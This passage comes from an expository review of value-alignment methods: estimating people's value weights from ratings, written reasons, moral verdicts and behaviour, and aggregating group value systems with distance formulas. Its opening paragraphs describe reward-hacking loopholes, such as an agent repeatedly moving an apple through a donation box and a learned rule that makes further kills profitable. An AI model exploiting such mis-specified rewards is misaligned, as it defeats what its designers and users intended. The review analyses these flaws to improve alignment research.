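Even the exact guarantee covers only the reward vector, which may differ from the values people had in mind, and an agent that trains for millions of steps has many chances to find the difference. In the apple game, for example, an agent with enough food loses 1 point of beneficence for taking an apple from the donation box and gains 0.7 for donating one. If donating earned 1.2, each round trip would add 0.2 to the agent's beneficence score, and a large enough weight on beneficence would make it profitable to move the same apple in and out of the box all day.

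Singh and colleagues report a subtler mismatch in Craftax. Their task on proportional force counts killing a hostile creature as a violation if it was more than five tiles away, and as self-defence if it was closer. Because the rule uses distance as a proxy for threat, killing a distant archer counts as a violation even if the archer shot first. The rule also had little to correct, since even an agent without ethical penalties almost never attacked from that far away.

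That shortage of violations caused trouble when Singh and colleagues fitted the decision rule to examples instead of writing it by hand. They labelled pairs of recorded runs according to their own ethical rule and trained a small neural network to reproduce the ordering. No run in the proportional-force data contained more than one violation, so the network had no examples showing how bad several would be. For runs with a game score of 40, it scored a run with one violation at −26.2 and a run with three at −21.9. An agent that had already killed once could therefore improve its result by killing twice more. The agents trained on this rule averaged about 1.5 points less than those trained on the handwritten one and were no safer. Singh and colleagues advise fitting such a rule only to data that contain violations to learn from.

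## Estimating weights from what people say and do

An agent that acts for a particular person needs that person's weights, and few people could simply write them down. Researchers estimate weights from four kinds of evidence:

| Source | What the person provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | A number for each value | Efficiency 8, sustainability 4 |
| Points with reasons | Points divided among concrete options, with comments | 40 of 100 points for local energy projects, "because they are cheaper" |
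| Verdicts on cases | A judgement about which actions are permissible | "She should give the cake to the child" |
| Behaviour | A record of choices | A month of car trips |

From top to bottom, people say less about their values, so the researcher has to assume more about how values lead to choices.

### Direct ratings

The easiest method is a questionnaire that asks people how important each value is to them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert et al., 2024) repeats two common criticisms, that such questionnaires are incomplete and that they ignore context.

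Ratings also lack units. A driver who rates efficiency at 8 and sustainability at 4 seems to want weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but she hasn't said which units of time and fuel those weights apply to. It is better to ask how many extra minutes she would drive to save a litre of fuel, because her answer is an exchange rate between time and fuel.

Survey answers can also measure something other than a weight. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio et al., 2024) uses the European Values Study, which asks people how important religion is in their lives. In Spain 40% considered it important, so Spain gets a preference of 0.40 for religiosity and 0.60 for permissiveness. Georgia gets 0.94 and 0.06. These numbers are shares of the population, so a country where 40% of people care about religion above everything else would get the same 0.40 as one where 40% care about it moderately.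 The question also doesn't mention permissiveness, which is assigned the remainder. The paper presents this as a simplified illustration, and it would be a mistake to give an agent such figures as a typical Spaniard's weights.

### Points and written reasons

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its future energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain in writing why they supported an option. Analysts read the explanations and identified the five values that people mentioned most often.

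Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a person who allocates 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. A table of ones and zeros records which values are relevant to which options for this person. Each value then collects the points of every option to which it is relevant:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{o} \text{relevant}(v, o) \times \text{points}(o)$$

| Option | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
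|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Residents do it themselves (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The market decides (10) | 10 | – | 10 | 10 | – |
| Large-scale generation in a few places (20) | 20 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Energy storage (0) | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Become a major supplier (0) | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |
| **Score** | **100** | **90** | **80** | **80** | **70** |

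Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the person's comments mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation moves ahead.

The comments can also change the table itself. At first, the table lists both nature and cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation and to becoming a major supplier. Suppose someone supports the first option for the sake of nature and the second for the sake of cooperation. The first comment suggests that nature matters more to them, and the second suggests the opposite. The method resolves the conflict by deleting whichever value the person left out of each comment, so cooperation no longer counts for large-scale generation. Without that deletion, cooperation would have scored 100 and tied for first place. (The illustration isn't quite consistent, because participants explained only options to which they gave points, and this person gave the last option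 none.)

Giving comments priority over choices rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. If so, their values should appear in the reasons they give. Choices alone are ambiguous, since a household may install solar panels to protect the climate, to save money, or both. But people may write whatever sounds respectable. If moral judgement is mostly fast intuition, as Haidt argues, many comments are explanations that people make up afterwards. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are modelling deliberation about values, which they separate from moral decision-making in Haidt's sense.

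Liscio and colleagues tested five ways of combining participants' choices and comments against the judgements of human evaluators. The estimates improved when the method dealt explicitly with conflicts between choices and comments. Some conflicts arise because the language software misreads a comment, and others because people choose against their stated values. The researchers therefore propose going back first to the participants whose estimated values differ most between their choices and their comments. In their test, this worked about as well as standard ways of selecting whom to ask. It also can't help with the 500 participants who wrote no comments.

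The scores are more reliable as a ranking than as weights. All five values are relevant to the first two options, so the 70 points given to those options raise every score by the same amount, and the ranking comes entirely from the other 30. Dividing the scores by their sum therefore gives weights between 0.17 and 0.24, which makes the person seem to care almost equally about all five values. Counting only the other 30 points gives cost-effectiveness a weight of 0.43 and self-determination a weight of 0. The problem affects the whole survey, because the first two options received just over half of all the points. Someone who gave all 100 points to those two options would have five tied values, however strong their real priorities were. A designer who wants weights from such a survey should include options that serve some of the values at the expense of others.

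### Verdicts on cases

A researcher can also ask which actions are right in particular cases and then search for weights that produce the same verdicts. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) does this with a model from moral philosophy that treats a decision as weighing reasons on a pair of scales. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an option, and it has a default weight. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel it.

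In one version of the example, a woman has promised her mother that she would eat a piece of cake, and her hungry niece is sitting next to her. She must either eat the cake or give it to the niece.

| Fact | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 |
| She would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | For giving it away | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | For giving it away | 2 |
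| The niece stole a toy that day | Against giving it away | 3 |

Eating the cake totals 4 and giving it away totals 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, so she has to eat the cake. Then the mother releases her from the promise, which cancels that reason, and the niece regrets the theft, which lowers the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Eating now totals 2 and giving totals 4, so she has to give the cake away. If only one of these changes had happened, the options would have tied and both would be permissible.

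To estimate the weights, the program runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose we know every weight except that of the niece's hunger, $h$. From the verdict that the woman must give the cake away in the final version, we can infer that $h + 2 - 1 > 2$, so $h$ can be any number above 1. If a judge says that both options are permissible when the mother has released her but the niece has no regrets, then $h + 2 - 3 = 2$, so $h$ must be 3. Close cases therefore narrow down the weights much more than clear ones do, although people probably also disagree more about close cases.

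When many weights are unknown, Alcaraz and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It starts with ten lists of weights and counts how many verdicts each list reproduces. It keeps the best lists, combines parts of two lists to make each new one, and occasionally changes a weight at random. After 100 rounds, it returns the best list found.

They tested the program on artificial cases, for which a computer drew the weights, calculated the verdicts and hid the weights from the program. The program learned from 200 cases and predicted the permissible options in 300 others. With 50 facts, it was right about 90% of the time or slightly more, depending on the formula for strengthening and weakening reasons. Replacing the verdicts in 40% of the training cases with random ones barely changed its accuracy.

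Those results look less impressive given that Alcaraz and colleagues still predicted 62% to 73% of the cases correctly when they gave every fact the same weight. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which facts count for which options, and a person has to supply that information. (The article reports that learning the weights added 30 to 40 percentage points, but its tables show a gain of 22 to 28.) Random errors are also the easiest kind to handle, because they don't favour any one set of wrong weights. If all the judges give promises too little weight, the program will learn to do the same.

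Unlike the other sources, such as a driver's trips, verdicts measure what people think is right, perhaps for everyone, rather than what they want. Weights estimated from verdicts therefore suit an agent that should follow the judges' morality, but they may describe the judges' own conduct poorly.

### Learning a grounding from comparisons

When behaviour is the only evidence, nobody has mentioned any values, so the researcher needs alignment scores before estimating weights. In a February 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the scores and the weights in two separate steps.

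They start from a list of values and assume that everyone in the domain understands these values in roughly the same way. They also assume that scores add up over a trajectory and that people use a weighted sum with no negative weights. The last assumption is that people choose rationally by that sum and use other considerations only to break ties.

The first step is learning the grounding. Watching people who pursue a single value isn't enough, because it reveals only their favourite option. If someone always picks action *a* over *b* and *c*, we learn nothing about whether *b* is better than *c*. Experts therefore compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and state how strongly they favour one of them. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1:

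$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

Here $A(\tau)$ and $A(\tau')$ are the alignment scores of the two trajectories. In the driving example, the highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability, which gives 0.69 in its favour. The city centre leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives 0.57. A result of 0.5 would mean the two routes had equal scores.

A neural network assigns a score to each step and adds these up to predict $p$, its own version of $y$. Training reduces the average error

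$$-\big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

over all the comparisons, and this is smallest when $p$ equals $y$. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if training reaches the minimum and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. Adding the same constant to every trajectory can't change which one wins.

The strength of each answer matters. If experts said only that the highway is more sustainable and the city centre more efficient, the network couldn't distinguish a lead of 0.8 from one of 0.3, and the choice of route depends on that difference. Real experts can't be expected to answer "0.69", so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people rate each trajectory on a scale and the program put the ratings into the formula. The rating scale then becomes the unit of measurement, so experts should use the same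 scale for every value.

### From behaviour to weights

The second step is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for rewards that explain observed behaviour. The grounding is already known, so only the weights need to be estimated.

The program guesses some weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often this imagined agent and the real one take each action in each state. After each comparison, it adjusts the weight of value $i$:

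$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \lambda \sum_{s,a} \big(\hat{\mu}(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)\, R_i(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is how often the real agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat{\mu}$ is how often the imagined agent does, $R_i$ is the alignment score for value $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. The sum is the imagined agent's total score on value $i$ minus the real agent's. If the imagined driver burns more fuel than the real one, the weight on sustainability goes up. The process stops when the two behave alike.

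Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen themselves. The firefighter simulation has 1,200 states, seven actions and two values, professionalism and proximity. Simulated experts supplied 10,000 comparisons for each value. The program then estimated the weights of six firefighters to within 0.002. On 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, the learned value systems agreed with the true ones more than 99% of the time.

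This is close to a best case because the program had direct access to the policies that generated the firefighters' behaviour, so it didn't have to estimate their habits from a few dozen recorded fires. The firefighters also chose their actions by the same formula that the program used to predict them. A program learning from real people would have neither advantage, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold exactly.

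### Drivers who take the same roads

The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. The map is real, but the drivers are simulated, and simple rules assign each segment a fuel consumption, a comfort cost and a travel time. These stand for sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the grounding almost perfectly and reproduced the routes of all ten drivers, apart from choices between equally good routes. Yet some of the weights were wrong:

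| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gives it a weight of about 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks like one who wants to save fuel. In their data, the first driver and the one with equal weights have almost identical average totals per trip, differing by at most 0.002 on any value, even though the first ignores sustainability and the other gives it a third of the total weight.

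Testing the agent only on the old map would not reveal the error, but the error matters when the roads change. Suppose a new road is slower, equally comfortable and much more economical. The first driver would never take it. An agent with the learned weights would take it whenever the fuel saved was more than about three times the time lost, in the model's units (0.447 divided by 0.148).

Collecting more of the same trips doesn't solve this problem. A driver's choice of the highway shows only that her weights lie in the range where the highway wins, and another hundred identical trips leave that range unchanged. The firefighters' weights were probably easier to identify partly because their choices were somewhat random, and the frequency of their second-best action indicated how close it was to the best. The simulated drivers always took the best route, so to narrow the range for them, a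 researcher needs to simulate choices in which fuel and time favour different roads.

### Habits and constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning attributes everything that influences behaviour to the weights, unless the model of the environment already accounts for it. In the two-route example, a driver who prefers the route through the city centre must give efficiency a weight of at least about 0.73. But if she takes that route because she has to drop her son off at school, the program would still give fuel a very low weight. Her car would then keep taking her through the traffic during the school holidays.

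A researcher who knows about the school can easily add the stop to the simulated environment and compare only routes that include it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest handling norms in a similar way, by building the chance of detection and punishment into the consequences of an action. A driver who avoids an illegal turn for fear of a fine then doesn't look like someone who enjoys the longer route. Constraints that nobody recorded are difficult to handle, such as a bad back, a tight budget or a boss who checks the mileage.

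Habit is harder to model, but some choices can suggest it. If roadworks make the city route worse than the alternative on both time and fuel and the driver still takes it, no positive weights on those two values can explain her choice. Either the list lacks a value or something other than values, such as habit, affected her choice. Researchers should look for such choices before estimating weights, because the program will return a set of weights even if it can't explain them.

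Mistakes cause a similar problem. A driver who takes a strange route may have unusual values, or may have ordinary values and plan badly. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are. A researcher has to assume something about one to learn the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose rationally, and they expect real training data to be relatively easy to obtain by observing people who behave optimally. Records of behaviour are easy to collect, but it is much less clear that the recorded behaviour is optimal.

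### Values or norms?

People also do things because others expect them to. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) studies whether an observer can separate this motive from a person's own values. It uses the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, here 1,000. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, both get nothing.

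Their simulated proposers have two hidden settings. One is how much more they value wealth than fairness, which determines the amount they would demand if they followed only their values. The other, $v$, is the weight they put on their own values as opposed to the norm:

$$\text{demand} = v \times \text{value demand} + (1 - v) \times \text{norm demand}$$

Proposers infer the norm from other players' reactions. It is the midpoint between the lowest demand that anyone has rejected and the highest that anyone has accepted. If those are 700 and 600, the norm is 650, and three quite different people can all demand 600:

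| Proposer | Value demand | Weight on own values | Demand when the norm is 650 | Demand when the norm is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Balances both | 550 | 1/2 | 600 | 575 |
| Fair-minded conformist | 500 | 1/3 | 600 | 567 |

The third proposer prefers an equal split and asks for more only because it seems normal. An observer who sees one round can't distinguish this person from the first. If the other player then rejects 600, the norm drops to 600, and the three demands are no longer the same.

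The same thing happened in 100 simulated games. When the observer had seen up to four rounds, an average of 69 combinations of settings explained the demands equally well. After ten rounds, only 57% of the estimates were unique, although the observer knew the exact formula and checked every combination on a fine grid.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the observer ask questions. In one version, the observer kept playing and chose its replies to expose the proposer to new norms. This raised the share of unique estimates to 87% but took about eight extra rounds. In the other version, it asked what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier round had ended differently. This raised the share to 84% with about two questions. The second method is more efficient but may be too hard for real people, who would have to remember what seemed normal several rounds ago. When the observer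 could set the norm directly, up to 97% of the estimates were unique, which confirms that too little variation in the norm had prevented unique estimates.

These tests used only simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had tuned to resemble 5,950 human demands and replies. A real person's behaviour would depend on more than two settings, so the ambiguity should be greater with real people. An agent that mistakes a norm for a value will also make errors when it moves to a group with different norms. If it learned from the fair-minded conformist among hard bargainers, it would keep bargaining hard on that person's behalf in a group where everyone splits equally.

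### Learning the value systems of a group

Estimating each person's weights separately requires a lot of data from everyone. In a follow-up study, also from February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society shares one grounding and contains a limited number of value systems. They cluster people with similar priorities and estimate one set of weights for each cluster. This keeps disagreements visible, unlike a single consensus value system.

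The evidence again consists of comparisons between two trajectories. For each pair, the agent reports which trajectory is better on each value and which it prefers overall. Unlike observed behaviour, these answers also cover options that the agent would never choose. They give the direction of a preference, or indifference, but not how strong the preference is.

The program assigns each agent to the cluster whose weights best reproduce its overall preferences, improves the grounding and the weights to fit the new assignment, and repeats. It prioritizes getting the grounding right, because the weights would otherwise compensate for errors in the scores. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any cluster's weights and asks the agents to compare new trajectories from that policy. Without these comparisons, the program might learn to judge random behaviour accurately but not competent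 behaviour.

The measures all start from *discordance*, the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently:

- **Coherence** is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared grounding and each agent's own judgements about a value.
- **Representativeness** is 1 minus the average discordance between each agent's overall preferences and the value system of its cluster.
- **Conciseness** is the discordance between the two most similar clusters. If it is close to 0, at least one cluster is probably unnecessary.

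Giving every agent its own cluster would improve representativeness but usually reduce conciseness, so the program minimises the ratio $(1 - \text{representativeness}) / (1 + \text{conciseness})$.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation and on the simulated car that weighs achievement, comfort and safety. They compared it with PbMORL, an earlier method that learns rewards for several objectives from preferences, and with their own previous clustering method, which asks no new questions during training. These are averages over ten runs:

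| Measure | New method | PbMORL | Previous clustering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Firefighters: coherence on professionalism | 0.967 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| Firefighters: conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.163 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.771 |
| Car: coherence on safety | 0.883 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Car: coherence on comfort | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.628 |

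The new method wrongly predicted about 3% of the firefighters' preferences, compared with 8% for PbMORL. The new method's lead was much smaller in the car simulation, where the gap was not much larger than the variation between runs. PbMORL wasn't designed to find clusters, so the researchers had to add that step.

A representativeness of 0.968 does not mean that the program identified each agent's value system precisely. The two most similar firefighter clusters disagreed on only about 5% of pairs, so the program could put an agent in the wrong cluster and still predict most of the agent's preferences. In the car simulation, the program grouped agents with 14 different value systems into four to six clusters. Its grounding for comfort was also wrong on a quarter of the comparisons, which makes it hard to say what a cluster's weight on comfort means. Two clusters with clearly different preferences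 sometimes led to the same policy, as with the Shanghai drivers.

Above all, the "societies" were simulated, with 15 firefighters and 28 drivers. The researchers created three identical firefighters for each of five value systems and two identical drivers for each of 14, so the clusters existed by design. The agents also answered every question by formula and without fatigue. The published settings imply that each firefighter judged about 88,000 pairs of trajectories during training, which would take a person about six weeks of full-time work at ten seconds a pair. The new method does at least require answers only about each agent's own preferences, while PbMORL requires answers based on arbitrary weights, which no real person could give. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list reducing the number of questions as a goal for future work.

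*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) applies the group's earlier clustering method to a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The method assigned about 262 of them to a value system based mainly on comfort. It also achieved perfect coherence, but the researchers had defined the values in terms of the routes' features. The score therefore shows that the network reproduced the researchers' definitions, not that the passengers would agree with them. Nine choices also can't show whether someone who avoids changing trains values comfort or is travelling with a heavy suitcase.

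## Combining the value systems of several people

An agent often acts for several people at once. A municipality can adopt only one energy policy, and a delivery robot that serves a block of flats can take only one route at a time. Even with accurate estimates of everyone's weights, the designer has to choose how to combine their wishes, because people may want different things. Designers usually calculate a *consensus value system*, a single value system that represents the whole group.

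### Merging weights and merging meanings

If neighbours disagree about how much privacy counts and give it weights of 0.4 and 0.6, an obvious compromise is 0.5. Disagreements about what a value means are harder to resolve by compromise. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white clothes in Asian cultures. Averaging opposite scores cancels them out, as it did for security and gun ownership.

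Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend merging groundings only when people's interpretations differ slightly, and reconciling opposed interpretations before any calculation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a shared grounding, so they don't need to merge or reconcile interpretations.

Lera-Leri and colleagues merge people's alignment scores first and their weights second, in separate calculations, assuming that everyone uses the same list of values and the same options. Because the calculations are separate, someone who barely cares about a value has as much say in how the options score on it as someone who cares a lot. Suppose one resident gives security a weight of 0.8 and scores a hallway camera at 1 on it, while another gives security 0.2 and scores the camera at −1. Security contributes 0.8 to the camera's total for the first resident and −0.2 for the second, which averages 0.3 in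 favour of the camera. Averaging the weights and scores separately gives a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0, so security contributes nothing.

### The distance formula

Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the consensus that lies closest to all the individual value systems. They minimise

$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_i\,\big|T_i[j] - T_S[j]\big|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $T_i[j]$ is person $i$'s number for item $j$, which can be a weight, an alignment score or a position in a ranking. $T_S[j]$ is the consensus number for the same item. Here $w_i$ is the influence of person $i$, not the weight of a value, and it is often 1 for everybody.

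The parameter $p$, which is at least 1, sets how much large gaps count compared with small ones. With $p = 1$, a gap of 0.6 counts six times as much as a gap of 0.1. With $p = 2$ it counts 36 times as much, and as $p$ approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters.

Suppose five residents share the delivery robot. They assign weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 to quiet, and the rest to speed. The quiet route scores 0.8 on quiet and 0.2 on speed, and the fast route scores the reverse. The robot therefore takes the quiet route when the weight on quiet is above 0.5.

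| $p$ | Consensus weight on quiet | Average gap | Largest gap | Quiet route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (the median) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.38 | **0.62** |
| 2 | 0.38 (the mean) | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.43 | **0.57** |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midway between the extremes) | 0.31 | 0.35 | **0.53** | 0.47 |

The robot's choice changes between $p = 4$ and $p = 5$. At $p = \infty$, it takes a route that four of the five residents would have rejected. Those four could change their minds without affecting the result, as long as one of them stayed at 0.2 and the others stayed in the range from 0.2 to 0.9.

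The fifth resident gains by exaggerating if $p$ is large. Claiming a weight of 1 instead of 0.9 leaves the median at 0.30 but raises the mean to 0.40 and the midpoint to 0.60.

With more than two values, the consensus weights may not sum to 1. If three people each give 0.6 to a different value and 0.2 to the other two, every median is 0.2 and every midpoint is 0.4, so the medians sum to 0.6 and the midpoints to 1.2. The designer has to rescale the weights or use a calculation that requires them to sum to 1.

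Researchers call $p = 1$ utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, because it minimises the total gap. They call $p = \infty$ egalitarian, after John Rawls, because it minimises the largest gap for any one person. Both names fit only if a person's welfare falls as the consensus moves away from that person's own numbers.

### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the formula to 795 participants in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant's estimated value system included a ranking of five values, with 1 as the top position. These are the consensus positions:

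| $p$ | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Going from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduced the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from 3 positions to 2 and raised the average gap by up to 8%. That increase seems small, but the egalitarian consensus is a five-way tie, which gives the municipality no priorities. If at least one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, the midpoint is always 3, so most large groups would probably produce the same tie.

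Aggregation worked less well for the groundings, each participant's table of ones and zeros linking values to policy options. No link appeared in a majority of the tables, and the most common, leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge, appeared in 45%. The consensus table therefore contains only zeros with $p = 1$, while every entry is 0.5 with $p = \infty$. Both tables give all six policies the same total under any weights, so an agent could not choose between them. The average gap between the participants' tables and the consensus rises from about 0.09 with $p = 1$ to 0.5 with $p = \infty$. The article reports this as a sevenfold increase, but its published shares give a little over fivefold. Only the mean, $p = 2$, preserves the information that people connected leadership with one policy and self-determination with another.

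An egalitarian consensus can be further from the majority than it needs to be. The egalitarian rule minimises only the largest gap, so when several solutions tie, a program may return any of them. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, used comparisons of five criteria by seven recreational visitors to a Swedish forest. The egalitarian consensus had a largest gap of 4.00 and an average gap of 3.03. A consensus that combined $p = 1$ with $p = \infty$ had the same largest gap but an average gap of 1.13.

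Adding the two distances didn't work because the total gap was about 184 and the largest gap was 4, so the total determined the result. Salas-Molina and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the minimum it could reach on its own before adding them. This can't fix the Dutch ranking, because a value that some people put first and others last must be placed at exactly 3 to keep every gap to 2 or less.

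### Thirty-four European countries

In their second case, Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 34 countries in the European Values Study. They used population shares as the weights on religiosity and permissiveness, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe Europe. The last column below shows the merged weights multiplied by the merged scores for the statement that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a scale from −1 to 1.

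| $p$ | Religiosity, countries equal | Religiosity, influence by population | Homosexual couples as parents, influence by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

When influence depends on population, the preferred value changes from permissiveness to religiosity between $p = 2$ and $p = 3$. The verdict on homosexual couples changes earlier, between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, because the scores shift as well as the weights.

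At $p = \infty$, population has no effect, and the egalitarian consensus of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). Compared with the consensus at $p = 1$ with influence by population, it reduces Georgia's distance from the consensus from 0.50 to 0.36. Germany's distance grows from 0.08 to 0.22, and so does France's.

### Which minority does a high $p$ protect?

The European case also shows a problem with calling $p = \infty$ Rawlsian. Rawls was concerned with the people who are worst off, but the formula has no term for how a decision affects anyone, and it favours those whose opinions are furthest from the rest. Here it moves the consensus towards the most religious country and turns the verdict against homosexual couples, who are also a minority.

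Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend $p = \infty$ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter greatly to a few people but would get little general support. This works if people with restricted mobility hold the most extreme value system in the data. If someone else holds a more extreme one, perhaps a resident who objects to all public spending, the consensus moves towards that resident.

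They also suggest an intermediate $p$ to correct for low turnout. Only about 6.5% of Parisians voted in the city's 2023 participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money, and wealthier people are more likely to take part in such votes. But a higher $p$ helps poorer residents only if their views are unusual. Giving groups with low turnout more influence through $w_i$ addresses the problem directly, although this correction has no effect at $p = \infty$.

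Intermediate values of $p$ are also hard to interpret. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose calculating a *transition point*, the value of $p$ at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. It was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. The point beyond which the consensus was practically egalitarian varied more, from 6 or 7 for the European data to 13 or 15 for the Dutch data. A designer therefore can't reuse a "moderately egalitarian" $p$ from one project in another. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that the choice of $p$ is open to debate and that values other than 1, 2 and infinity have no simple meaning.

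Designers also have to choose how to measure distance. The formula above gives the same weight to swapping the first and second values in a ranking as to swapping the fourth and fifth, though the first swap will usually change more decisions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says the question of what makes a distance measure good is far from settled. Since such choices can produce different versions of alignment, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* calls for transparency about how designers aggregate values. A practical minimum would be to publish the decision under several values of $p$ and say where it changes.

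### Asking people which principle they favour

If $p$ is a moral choice, the people concerned could make it themselves. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri ask each person for weights, alignment scores, and a preference between utilitarianism and egalitarianism, such as 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.9 for egalitarianism.

Merging these preferences already requires a value of $p$. To avoid choosing one in advance, Trevorrow and Ajmeri merge the preferences many times, starting at $p = 1$ and increasing $p$ by 0.1 until the result hardly changes. They average the results and select the $p$ whose result is closest to that average. They then use this $p$ to merge the weights and the alignment scores.

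As the article describes it, this procedure has a serious flaw, because the $p$ it selects depends on how the answers are spread out and not on which principle people favour. If the weights of our five residents were instead their preferences for egalitarianism, the merged preference would range from 0.30 at $p = 1$ to 0.55 at $p = \infty$. Reversing every answer would turn most of the group into egalitarians, and the merged preference would range from 0.70 to 0.45. Since this is a mirror image of the first case, the same $p$ would come closest to the average.

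Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating countries as agents. The values were tradition and hedonism, and the decision was whether to support a social benefit scheme across the European Union. They inferred support for egalitarianism from agreement that differences in living standards should be small. Each of the 23 countries then "voted" for the consensus closest to its own value system, and the researchers counted the votes in two ways:

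| Method | First choices | Points for all rankings (Borda count) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical consensus ($p = 2.5$) | 10 | 76 |
| Transition point ($p = 2.2$) | 7 | 70 |
| Several values of $p$ at once | 1 | 39 |
| Utilitarian ($p = 1$) | 4 | 27 |
| Egalitarian ($p = 10$, as an approximation) | 1 | 18 |

The margin between the top two methods is small, and the methods produced almost identical value systems. Every method gave tradition a weight between 0.35 and 0.37, and support for the scheme ranged from −0.02 to 0. Countries were also typically closer to the transition-point consensus (median gap 0.062) than to the hierarchical one (0.114).

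The transition point won seven of eight further tests that used artificial preferences about principles. The hierarchical method won only when those preferences strongly supported the countries' own values. People may accept an unwelcome result more easily if they helped to choose the rule, which is a possible advantage of the hierarchical method that the votes don't measure. Testing this requires asking people after the decision.

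The method also depends on honest answers. Trevorrow and Ajmeri assume that people state their principles without considering their own position. But a resident with an unusual weight could claim to be an egalitarian in the hope of gaining influence.

### Choosing a fair action directly

An agent can also skip the shared value system and compare how each action would affect the people present. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for personal agents that work this way. Its example is a phone app that decides who can see its user's location. Frank has promised to let his mother Grace know where he is. He enjoys sharing his location publicly, but in Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who cares a lot about privacy and doesn't want his own location made public.

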